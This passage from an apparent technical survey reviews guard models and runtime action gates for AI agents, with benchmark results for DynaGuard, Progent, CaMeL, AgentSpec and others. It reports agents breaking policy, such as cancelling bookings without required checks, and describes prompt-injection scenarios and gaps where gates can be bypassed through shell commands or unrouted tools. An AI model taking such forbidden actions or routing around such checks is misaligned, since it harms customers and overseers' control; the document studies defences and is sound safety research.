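To fix this, the team added a penalty during training. For each version of a case, they calculated the average probability that the guard gave to the correct verdict on the *other* versions. They penalised the guard heavily if it was much more confident than that average, and lightly if it was much less confident. UniGuard's calibration errors were 6 to 10 points with the penalty and 25 to 38 without it.

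Leaving out the training step that matches versions of the same case cut average F1 by 20.5 points, while leaving out the calibration penalty hardly affected it. Calibration matters when a wrapper lets the guard decide clear cases and sends the rest to a person. With the penalty, UniGuard was confident enough to decide 73% to 78% of cases itself, compared with 34% to 42% without it. However, the version without the penalty was more accurate on the cases it did decide.

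All the training cases were synthetic or rewritten by a model, and real traces are messier. Pham and colleagues claim only that the guard can handle new formats, and don't claim that it can handle new kinds of harm.

### Rules the guard has never seen

DynaGuard was designed to enforce any rule a business might write. Its training data began with about 500 handwritten rules, such as "Do not give discounts", which language models expanded to 5,000. The training set combines these rules into 40,000 policies and includes generated conversations that obey or break them. The 543 conversations in the DynaBench test set use newly written policies that share no rules with the training set.

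Guards trained on fixed lists of harms did badly on these unseen rules, even when their instructions included the policy as a custom category. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 13.1% and WildGuard 20.9%, although they averaged 72.1% and 80.0% on six ordinary safety benchmarks. DynaGuard-8B scored 73.1% on the unseen rules and 81.1% on the safety benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, a general model from 2024, scored 70.1% on the unseen rules without special training.

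The team also trained a general model, Qwen3-4B, on different data. Its F1 on the unseen rules was 26.7% before training, 33.3% after training on safety data alone, and 75.4% after training on the varied business rules alone. So a guard needs practice with many different rules, and more examples of a few standard harms help much less.

PolicyGuard-4B also did well on unfamiliar types of website. Its benchmark covers five types, and Wen and colleagues trained the model on four at a time and tested it on the fifth. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the familiar sites and 90.8% on the new one. But a single language model had drafted rules for all five sites, so the new site's rules would have had a familiar style. People who relabelled a sample of cases agreed with the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time, so small differences between guards scoring around 90% mean little.

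### Changing the rule but not the content

A guard model could do well on unseen rules without reading them closely, because most businesses forbid similar things. For example, a conversation in which a customer pressures an agent into giving a discount looks like a violation even without seeing the policy. One way to test for this is to keep the conversation the same and change the rule.

Li and colleagues took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B and 82% for the version that reasons first. When the researchers deleted the whole policy, all three models flagged almost nothing. DynaGuard's verdict apparently depends on whether the policy contains any rules, but often not on whether one of them covers what happened. If the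 airline repealed its ban on discounts, such a guard might keep enforcing it.

The paper's own guard, LPG-4B, learns from a larger model that first works out what the user wants, then which rules apply, and finally what the verdict should be. LPG-4B compresses the first two steps into ten internal vectors instead of writing them out, then names the broken rule. This takes about 0.7 seconds, compared with 8.4 for the small reasoning model. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG-4B's accuracy was 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B's was 71.8%, a difference within the margin of error. LPG-4B was faster than DynaGuard-8B but not clearly better at following the changed rules.

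Song and colleagues built an image benchmark on this idea. Photographs of nudity, for instance, may be acceptable on a medical education site but not on one for families. The benchmark has 265 images and 28 policies, and nearly every image is allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. To compute their Policy Shift Score, they pair cases that have the same image but opposite correct verdicts. A pair counts only if the guard gets both right, so a guard that ignores the policy scores zero because it gives the same verdict twice.

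GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guard, had an average F1 of 59.2% but a Policy Shift Score of only 3.2%. It recognised risky images fairly well, but it gave nearly the same verdicts under every policy. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower F1, at 57.8%, and a much higher Policy Shift Score, at 45.5%. A business whose rules change would have chosen the wrong guard if it had compared the two on F1 alone.

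The team trained its own guards on matched pairs. If $q^+$ is an image with a policy that forbids it and $q^-$ is the same image with a policy that allows it, the training adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(q^+) - s(q^-)\,]\big),$$

where $s$ is the guard's score for "unsafe" and $m$ is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the forbidding policy produces a score at least $m$ higher than the allowing one. Since the image is the same, the guard can achieve this only by using the policy. The larger guard, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, reached an average F1 of 76.9% and a Policy Shift Score of 72.1%. Without the paired penalty, its F1 was 59.2%.

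Half of the test used policies that the guard had not trained on. On that half, PolicyShiftGuard-7B's F1 dropped from 86.8% to 67.0%, below the 74.2% of Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Its Policy Shift Score was still the highest, at 70.4%. People judged 90% of these cases correctly. All of this evidence comes from still images and short, tidy policies, so it may not apply to long conversations.

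*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, applies a similar remedy to text and images together. The team edited rules, for example by adding exemptions or widening what they cover, then relabelled the same content under each edited rule. On tests with changed rules, SingGuard was 74.2% accurate in its slowest mode, which works through the rules one by one, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

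### Interacting rules and invented rule systems

In all these tests, the guard can mostly consider each rule separately, but real policies have exceptions and defined terms. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle these, using 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model has to list every rule that the chatbot in the conversation broke.

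In one conversation, the founder of a startup wants to store customers' voice recordings without asking for consent each time, and the chatbot suggests fields for the database. The three policies treat this differently:

- **Separate rules.** One rule forbids suggesting such fields to someone who is trying to avoid consent checks. The chatbot broke it.
- **Interacting rules.** The same rule appears with an exception. If the user says that a boss is pushing for this, the chatbot may suggest the fields, but must warn that the boss's claim needs independent legal verification. The original rule no longer applies, and the chatbot broke the exception instead.
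- **Invented frameworks.** The policy uses made-up legal terms. A conversation enters "Contested Standing", for instance, when the user claims to be exempt from the law, and different duties then apply. The model has to learn these definitions from the policy itself.

GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases with separate rules, 35.3% with interacting rules and 12.9% with invented frameworks. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on separate rules (58.1%) and invented frameworks (13.7%), but worse on interacting rules (30.4%). These figures exclude cases that the models refused to judge (7.9% of all cases for GPT-5.5 and 5.1% for Claude Opus 4.7).

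Under this strict scoring, one missing or extra rule makes the whole answer wrong. If errors are independent, the $q^n$ formula for following many instructions at once applies here too, where $q$ is the chance of judging one rule correctly. The policies average 16.1 rules when the rules are separate, 28.7 when they interact and 33.0 in invented frameworks, so GPT-5.5's scores imply a $q$ of about 96.2%, 96.4% and 94.0% respectively. By this rough estimate, its score fell from separate to interacting rules mainly because the policies got longer, and only the invented frameworks made it noticeably worse at judging a rule. The estimate may hide some difficulty, since many of the added rules plainly don't apply and are easy to get right. Most models' errors with interacting rules involved exceptions. The models tended to apply an exception when a single phrase matched, even if the rest of the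 conversation showed that it didn't apply.

A more lenient score allows some mistakes. For example, if a conversation breaks six rules, the loosest setting accepts an answer that misses one of them and includes one extra. GPT-5.5's averages over four settings were 70.7%, 56.8% and 32.9%, so the invented frameworks remain difficult even with partial credit.

An airline that only wants to block bad replies doesn't need an exact list of the rules they break. With invented frameworks, GPT-5.5 sometimes named the clause that set an extra condition instead of the rule that the clause modified, but it would still have been right to block the reply. The exact list matters when the wrapper tells the agent what to fix. The average conversation in SafePyramid breaks between five and seven rules, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how often a guard would flag a conversation that breaks no rules.

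The answer key can also be questionable. In the voice recording example, the chatbot said that authority claims "need verification", but the key marks the exception as broken, presumably because the chatbot didn't mention independent legal review. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the labels. Experts who checked a sample agreed with over 90% of the labels, but nobody measured how well people do the task.

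Zhang and colleagues also tried asking about one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model's combined answers matched the exact set. Only GPT-5.5 and the two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard family took both forms of the test, because the other guards can't output a list of rules.

| Model | Separate: whole policy | Separate: rule by rule | Interacting: whole policy | Interacting: rule by rule | Invented: whole policy | Invented: rule by rule |
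|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 47.8 | 35.3 | 51.5 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6 | 46.5 | 2.0 | 42.3 | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 36.8 | 37.5 | 2.3 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | – | 26.7 | – | 6.2 | – | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | – | 6.5 | – | 0.0 | – | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen | – | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | – | 0.1 |

Sorting the policy in advance raised the larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard model's score on interacting rules from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model evidently understood many of the rules but couldn't work out from a long list which ones affected which. GPT-5.5 gained 16 points on interacting rules. Sorting helped little with invented frameworks, so unfamiliar concepts are a separate difficulty. DynaGuard-8B, which handled unseen business rules fairly well, almost never found the exact set at any level.

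More reasoning helped with the harder policies. Increasing GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high raised its lenient score by 5.5 points on interacting rules and 14.5 points on invented frameworks, but made little difference on separate rules. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside a coding harness, a wrapper that let it work through the policy in steps, raised its exact score on interacting rules from 33.3% to 41.1% on a subset of cases.

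An airline could prepare its policy in the same way, by storing each rule with its exceptions and definitions and having the guard check one such bundle at a time. Someone would have to work out which clauses belong together, as the benchmark's designers did for the models. The airline would also pay for one run of the guard per rule, and each added check could wrongly flag more replies. If each of 30 checks wrongly flagged 1% of innocent replies, independently of the others, the guard would flag 26% of innocent replies.

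## Rules checked before an agent acts

Tool calls are easier to check than prose because ordinary code can compare them with a rule. When the airline's agent proposes a call, the wrapper holds it and sends it to the action gate with the trace so far. The gate can let the call run, change it (for example, by lowering a refund to the amount the policy allows), ask a person, or refuse it. After a refusal, the model usually gets an error message instead of a result.

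### What a guarantee requires

Any gate, including the airline's three-state machine, can guarantee a rule only if every relevant action passes through it, the agent can't alter it, and it has the facts the rule depends on.

Actions can bypass a gate because of where it is installed. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to install its gate. A developer can add it to the agent's code, or a user can leave the agent unchanged and route its connections to external tools through a separate program that checks the calls. The second way is easier, but calls to tools built into the agent never pass through that program, so it can't block them.

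A check can also run before the relevant facts are known. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a caregiver who sends a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. A check on the plan can confirm that the robot may enter those rooms. It can't detect that room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure when the robot gets there, or that the robot is moving too fast in a dim corridor. They conclude that at least three checks are necessary to certify an agent's safety. This seems right for robots but too strong for an airline. A booking change takes effect at once, so a check placed just before it can use all the facts known by then, including the current fare.

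The airline can stop the agent from altering the gate by keeping the gate's code, rules and records where the agent has no permission to write. This is harder if a model revises the rules during the task. If that model reads text written by strangers, a stranger may be able to get it to loosen the rules.

### AgentSpec: triggers, conditions and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. The airline's rule about identity and confirmation becomes two rules:

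```
rule @verify_identity
trigger commit_change
check !identity_verified
enforce stop
end

rule @confirm_change
trigger commit_change
check True
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". An AgentSpec rule takes effect only when all its conditions hold, and the language has no "or", so the airline needs two rules.

The `stop` response ends the task. `user_inspection` pauses the agent and asks the user whether to go ahead. Of the other two responses, `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it is about to break and has it plan a different action, and `invoke_action` runs an action the developer chose in advance.

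The second rule could fix the weakness in the airline's `confirmed` argument. If the wrapper shows the customer the booking and price from the pending call, and the customer presses a button to confirm, the confirmation no longer passes through the model.

Each condition is a Python function that can use the user's request and the trace, so a rule can depend on anything a programmer can compute from the trace, such as whether the identity check succeeded or how many changes the agent has made. Rules about what must happen later are harder to enforce. AgentSpec can trigger a rule when the agent tries to finish, so the airline could check for a payment without a ticket and have the wrapper issue the ticket. This works only for steps the wrapper can carry out alone.

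AgentSpec doesn't track where data came from, either. One rule for code-writing agents is meant to stop programs from spreading content from untrusted websites. It flags any program that fetches from a site outside an approved list and writes output, even if the output contains nothing from the site.

### How AgentSpec performed

The main tests used human-written rules. To test them on code, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 750 risky instructions, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper reports a rate of over 90%, which fits the data if two categories are left out. In those categories, the agent wrote 58 programs without the requested flaw, and the rules correctly did not flag them. The researchers also inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so blocking every flagged program would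 have stopped some acceptable code.

For household robots, the test had ten categories of hazard, such as fire and electric shock. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out some hazardous instructions in nine of the ten, including 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With AgentSpec, it carried out no hazardous instructions, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule covered 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios. It let the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, such as a houseplant but not a laptop. A rule like this also stops the robot from pouring liquid onto any harmless object that the rule's author forgot to list.

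AgentSpec kept a simulated car within the law in all eight driving scenarios tested. The rules came from an earlier project on repairing these same violations, so the result shows that AgentSpec can enforce the rules but doesn't show how they would work in new situations.

Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds in the code and household tests, where tasks lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average.

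The team also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. Its rules caught 71% of the household hazards and prevented law-breaking in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some of the rules were crude. One banned pouring, and another made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

### Progent: only the privileges a task needs

An airline's agent may have thirteen tools, but a customer who wants to change one booking needs only a few of them. Progent applies the security principle of *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions that its current task requires. In simplified form, the policy for this customer might be:

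```
allow get_booking when booking == "K7M2QP"
allow search_flights
allow commit_change when booking == "K7M2QP" and extra_cost <= 100
```

Progent also has `forbid` rules, which take priority over `allow` rules. It blocks any call that matches no rule. After blocking a call, it can end the run, ask the user, or send the model a message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try something else.

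Nobody could write a separate policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts one from the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. This creates the risk that a stranger's text will loosen the rules. To control it, Progent compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of all tool calls that $P$ allows, the update is a *narrowing* when

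$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

and otherwise an *expansion*. The logic solver Z3 decides which it is. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but an expansion needs approval from a person or from a setting that someone has chosen in advance.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy lets the agent only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the next policy adds tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. This expansion needs approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the policy narrows so that the agent can post only to that name. One of the recent messages then contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, an attack called *prompt injection*. If the agent tries to follow the instruction, Progent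 blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. If the model that updates the policy is also misled and tries to allow it, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

The team tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants such instructions in the data that agents read while doing banking, travel and office tasks. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, without reducing the share of ordinary tasks completed. But the approver in this test accepted every expansion, so the solver's check never stopped one. The result is evidence that the model, GPT-4o, wrote sensible policies, but the test didn't check the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. When people reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the attack success rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so these reviews need not take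 much time.

A Progent condition can refer only to the arguments of the current call. It can cap the extra cost of a change or require a particular booking number, but it can't use the trace, so it can't directly require an identity check before a change. The airline could get the same effect by withholding permission for `commit_change` until the check succeeds and then approving an expansion of the agent's permissions. The order of the two steps would then depend on whoever approves the expansion.

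Progent doesn't restrict what the agent writes to the customer. It also can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls, such as hidden text that persuades the agent to choose one of several suitable products. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

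### CaMeL: a plan kept apart from untrusted data

Even a permitted call can do harm if an attacker supplies one of its arguments. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to send an itinerary to a colleague, Sam, whose email address is in the booking notes. The agent has to be allowed to send the itinerary, but anyone who can edit the notes could replace Sam's address with their own.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses this by tracking the source of every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works and add a way to check the agent's plan in advance. A *privileged* model reads the customer's request, but not the notes, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python:

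```
notes = get_notes("K7M2QP")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Sam's email address", notes)
send_itinerary("K7M2QP", address)
```

CaMeL then carries out the plan as follows:

1. A program called the interpreter fetches the notes and labels them with their source.
2. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted.
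3. Before sending the itinerary, the interpreter runs a policy function, which receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction in the notes to cancel the booking has no effect because the plan has no such step. If the notes contain an attacker's address, the policy can use the address's label to deny the call. A strict policy would also deny a call that uses Sam's real address, which has the same label, so the airline would need to ask the customer about it. A second label on each value lists who may read it, so a policy can keep one customer's itinerary from reaching another.

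CaMeL suits rules about where an argument came from and who may receive it, but not rules about order or about what must eventually happen, because its policy checks one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, including one that required it to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. They then wrote a separate plan to break each rule. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only the plan that used an untrusted internet address, while their extension, CaMeLoT, caught all seven. They had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test illustrates CaMeL's limits but doesn't measure how often those limits matter.

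CaMeLoT turns the plan into a state machine and searches every path through it for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model and prompts it for a better plan. This partly overcomes the limit on gates that can only block actions, because CaMeLoT checks the whole plan and can reject one that takes a payment but never issues a ticket. It guarantees only that the plan contains the step, and the call can still fail when it runs.

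A check on the plan also lacks facts that emerge later, such as who can read a shared file when the plan runs. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies tested, and leaves the other six to CaMeL's own checks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python, such as variables whose type can change, make plans hard to analyse in advance. CaMeLoT avoids some of this difficulty because CaMeL's version of Python excludes certain kinds of loop. However, CaMeLoT assumes that the remaining loops may run any number of times, so it blocks some safe plans.

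These restrictions have a cost even when nobody attacks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner, both systems blocked 17 of 97 ordinary tasks.

Tracking sources doesn't solve the airline's confirmation problem either. CaMeLoT treats fixed values in the plan as trusted, so if the privileged model writes `confirmed=True`, a rule that requires a trusted value will accept it.

### GRACE: permissions with reasons

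These gates apply a rule regardless of its purpose. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that reasons explicitly about what to do when rules conflict. A *moral module* works out which types of action are permissible, the agent chooses an action of one of those types, and a guard checks that the action is of a permissible type. A *moral advisor*, such as a person or a committee, can object afterwards and give a reason, which the moral module adds to its rules.

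Each rule in the moral module links a fact to a type of action, and some rules take priority over others. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules. The first says that if information is private, that is a reason to protect it. The second says that if a patient explicitly wishes for something, that is a reason to follow the wish. The second rule takes priority if the two conflict.

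A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private and they have expressed no wish, so the only type of action allowed is protecting the location. The assistant can't alert the emergency services, and does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds reporting such risks as a third rule and gives it priority over privacy.

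Next, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule supports reporting the danger, and the rule about wishes supports staying silent. Nobody has ranked these two rules, so both actions are permissible and the agent's own model chooses between them. In the demonstration, it selects the call for help. The guard could still reject the call if the number didn't belong to an emergency service.

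This example has only been worked out on paper. It shows that people can trace and correct the reasoning, but also that the module leaves a life-or-death decision to the model it is supposed to constrain. Another ruling from the advisor would settle this conflict, but not unforeseen ones.

GRACE's approach might help the airline customer stuck in traffic, because their clear advance permission could outrank the rule requiring a fresh "yes". But some part of the system must first recognise the message as clear permission. Similarly, the guard must classify whether a particular phone call counts as "reporting a risk". Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings this check can only be probabilistic.

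### Gates in coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents already rely on much simpler gates. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness with three of them:

- A workspace guard works out which file each path really leads to, and rejects any file outside the project folder. This includes files that the agent tries to reach through a link inside the folder.
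- A read-before-write check refuses to change a file that the agent hasn't read in the current session. It also stores a fingerprint of the file's contents, so it can detect whether something else has changed the file since.
- A permission layer classifies each action as "allow", "ask" or "deny".

If an action fails, the model receives the error as an ordinary result and can try again.

The read-before-write check works like the airline's rule, except that it requires reading instead of confirmation. With a similar fingerprint, the airline's gate could require a new "yes" if the price had changed since the customer agreed.

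In the same harness, the dedicated file tools enforce read-before-write, but the agent can avoid this check by overwriting files with shell commands. In one version, the researchers removed the check when they removed the file tools and left the agent with shell commands. The study kept the safety layer fixed while it varied other components, so it doesn't measure how much harm these gates prevent.

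### When permitted actions add up

A gate that checks each call separately can allow a series of calls whose combined result is forbidden. Suppose the airline lets its agent give credits of up to $50 for poor service. A customer complains about a delay, a cold meal, a broken screen and so on, and receives eight $50 credits. Each is within the limit, but together they come to $400.

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) borrow a method from robotics, where engineers define safety over a machine's whole path. Like a shield, this method permits an action only if the system will stay within a set of safe states.

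For the airline, let $s$ be the total credit given so far, in dollars, and call a state safe if $s \le 100$. A credit of $c$ dollars raises the total to $s + c$, so the gate permits it only if $c \le 100 - s$. After two 50-dollar credits, the gate blocks any further credit.

An AgentSpec condition could enforce this limit by adding up the credits in the trace. A fixed Progent policy couldn't, because its conditions apply to one call at a time. CaMeL's policies have much the same problem. The AgentSpec condition would still miss credits from an earlier conversation unless it also looked them up in the airline's database.

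Running totals work when someone can say in advance what to count, but some sequences go wrong in ways that are hard to measure. In an example from Ramnauth and colleagues, a person tells a support chatbot that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the chatbot suggests that they rest and come back to it tomorrow. A check on that message alone might pass it because it is polite and mentions nothing dangerous, but the reply could end the conversation with someone at risk. As a future extension, Ramnauth and colleagues suggest having a model simulate the next few turns before the reply is sent. This would depend on how well the model can predict what a distressed person will do.

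Their existing system, Grounded Observer, scores each proposed reply against rules for the conversation so far. In their example, a frustrated user should get a reply with an empathy score of at least 0.50. A reply that scores 0.47 passes if the designers set a tolerance of 0.05, but with a tolerance of 0.01 the model has to try again. The team has used the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. The system gives no absolute guarantee, because the scores are estimates and nobody can define social norms precisely.

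Dantas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the wider field. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They rank safety over whole plans among the most important open problems. For now, an airline can keep exact totals of credits, booking changes and anything else it thinks to count, but a harmful sequence of actions that nobody anticipated may still pass every check.

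## What happens after an action is blocked

When the airline's gate blocks a booking change that the customer never confirmed, it prevents a mistake, but the customer still has the old flight. The agent must then get the confirmation and try again, explain why the policy forbids the change, or pass the conversation to an employee. A count of blocked calls doesn't show how often the agent succeeds at any of these.

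### Safe and unsafe successes

In a τ²-Bench case described by He and colleagues, a customer asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The policy requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The agent skipped the check and cancelled both, and it got full marks because cancelling was the expected outcome.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, use three rates to separate such cases from clean ones. For task $i$, let $R_i$ be 1 if the agent completed it correctly and 0 if not, and let $V_i$ be 1 if the agent broke a rule on the way. Over $n$ tasks, the success rate, safe success rate and unsafe success rate are

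$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i(1 - V_i), \qquad \text{USR} = \text{SR} - \text{SSR}.$$

Suppose the airline's agent handles 100 legitimate requests without a gate and completes 60 of them, including 20 with a breach. The airline then adds a gate that catches every breach.

| Setup | Success rate | Safe success rate | Unsafe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
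| No gate | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Gate, and the agent gives up after every block | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Gate, and the agent recovers from half of the blocks | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The same, but the gate also wrongly stops a tenth of the safe tasks | 46% | 46% | 0% |

If the agent gives up after every block, the gate removes all the unsafe successes without adding a single safe one. More generally, let $\rho$ be the share of unsafe successes that the agent turns into safe ones after a block, and $o$ the share of safe successes that the gate wrongly stops. Ignoring tasks that the agent would have failed anyway, the new safe success rate is

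$$\text{SSR}_{\text{gate}} = (1 - o)\,\text{SSR} + \rho\,\text{USR}.$$

A better gate can reduce $o$, but $\rho$ also depends on what the agent does next.

### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues measured these rates for two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the same τ-bench airline and online-shop tasks that Kamath and colleagues used for Agent-C. All three of their setups included the policy in the model's prompt.

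- In Tool-Calling, the model proposes a call and the wrapper runs it immediately.
- In Triad, the same model plays three parts. It plans the next step, proposes a call, and then acts as a verifier that approves or rejects the call.
- Triad-Safety works like Triad, but the verifier's instructions also contain the policy's rules.

When the verifier rejects an action, the model receives the reason and can try again. If the verifier rejects three attempts in the same turn, the wrapper lets the third through. Three runs of every combination gave 2,970 episodes. The table shows the success rate followed by the safe success rate, in percent, and how many tokens the two verifier setups used compared with Tool-Calling.

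| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety | Tokens with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 | 2.7 to 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 | 2.0 to 2.2 times |

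The researchers call the extra computation and longer exchanges the *verifier tax*. The verifier at least doubled the number of tokens and intercepted up to 94% of violations, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings.

The paper's abstract gives this 94% as a share of non-compliant actions, while its introduction and conclusion give it as a share of episodes. The detailed results support the first reading, because they define the rate as the chance that the verifier stops a non-compliant proposal before it runs. The highest value, 94.1%, came from GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. For that model, the paper lists 188 interventions with Triad and 157 with Triad-Safety, across 345 shop episodes each. The verifier therefore can't have intervened in more than about 55% of episodes in either setup.

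The difference matters because one breach makes a whole episode unsafe. If a verifier catches each forbidden call with probability 0.941, independently of the others, an agent that attempts ten such calls has a 46% chance of getting at least one through.

Few episodes with an intervention ended in success. The paper reports recovery rates from nearly zero on the shop tasks to 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on the airline tasks. These rates include any correct completion after an intervention, even an unsafe one. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of zero on the shop tasks is based on only three rejections that the researchers classed as safety rejections. After its other rejections on those tasks, the model succeeded about 17% of the time.

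### How much of the failure came from blocking

These results are only weak evidence that blocking prevents agents from finishing their work, because the safe success rate was already close to zero without a verifier. With GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, the verifier raised that rate from 0.7% to about 5%.

Rejections were also only weakly linked to failure. In the two verifier setups, agents succeeded in 21.3% of episodes with neither a rejection nor a tool error, and in 18.7% of those with a rejection alone. The success rate was 13.1% with a tool error alone, such as a badly formed call, and 7.7% with both. The groups may differ in difficulty, but these rates suggest that most failures came from the models' limited ability.

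The verifier was not a hard constraint either, since it was the same small language model that proposed the calls and could approve a forbidden one. Agents often invented identifiers, which the researchers' audit counted as a violation even in a search, but the verifier was instructed to approve every search. The audit and the verifier therefore probably applied different standards, which may explain why nearly every success was unsafe despite the verifier's 94% interception rate.

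Letting the third rejected attempt through is a more obvious weakness, but it rarely happened. Only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier reached a third rejection, and only one of those succeeded. When the researchers recalculated the results as if the wrapper had ended those episodes, one setting lost one success and the others didn't change.

The study shows that catching most forbidden actions isn't enough for an agent to complete tasks safely. It can't show how a reliable gate would affect a capable agent. Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for the verifier tax Very Low and called for independent replication.

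### A reliable gate that gives reasons

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a gate made of ordinary code. They wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the gate allows a call only if the rules do. They ran it on 278 τ²-Bench tasks using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. When the gate blocked a call, the agent in one version received only a notice that the call hadn't run, while in the other it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

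| Setup | Success rate | Blocked calls | Blocked actions later completed properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 72.7% | – | – |
| Gate without reasons | 68.9% | 983 | 34 of 620 (5.5%) |
| Gate with reasons | 70.9% | 719 | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

Task success fell by 3.8 points when the gate gave no reasons for blocking an action, and by 1.8 points when it did. The 1.8-point drop was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two versions of the gate. But models repeated blocked actions less often when given reasons. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, tried each blocked action about 1.9 times without reasons and 1.4 times with them.

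The 9.1% recovery rate counts actions rather than tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the 70.9% success rate. It can also be low even when the model responds well, because many blocked actions should never happen, such as cancelling a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable. The right response in those cases is to explain the rule, which this measure doesn't count as a recovery.

The safe success rate gives a fairer comparison. Without the gate, agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 28 of the 1,390 episodes. If those were the only unsafe episodes, the safe success rate without the gate was between 70.7% and 72.7%. With the gate giving reasons for its blocks, the rate was 70.9%, judged by the same formal rules. This gate therefore had almost no verifier tax, measured in completed tasks, but there were also few unsafe successes for it to convert.

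A gate reduces an agent's success on legitimate tasks much more when it leaves the agent no permitted way to complete them. Sankar and colleagues also used DTap, a benchmark that attacks agents with malicious instructions, and let the agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because many of those tasks required changing data. The telecom tasks rarely required this, and the agents completed about 75% of them with or without the gate.

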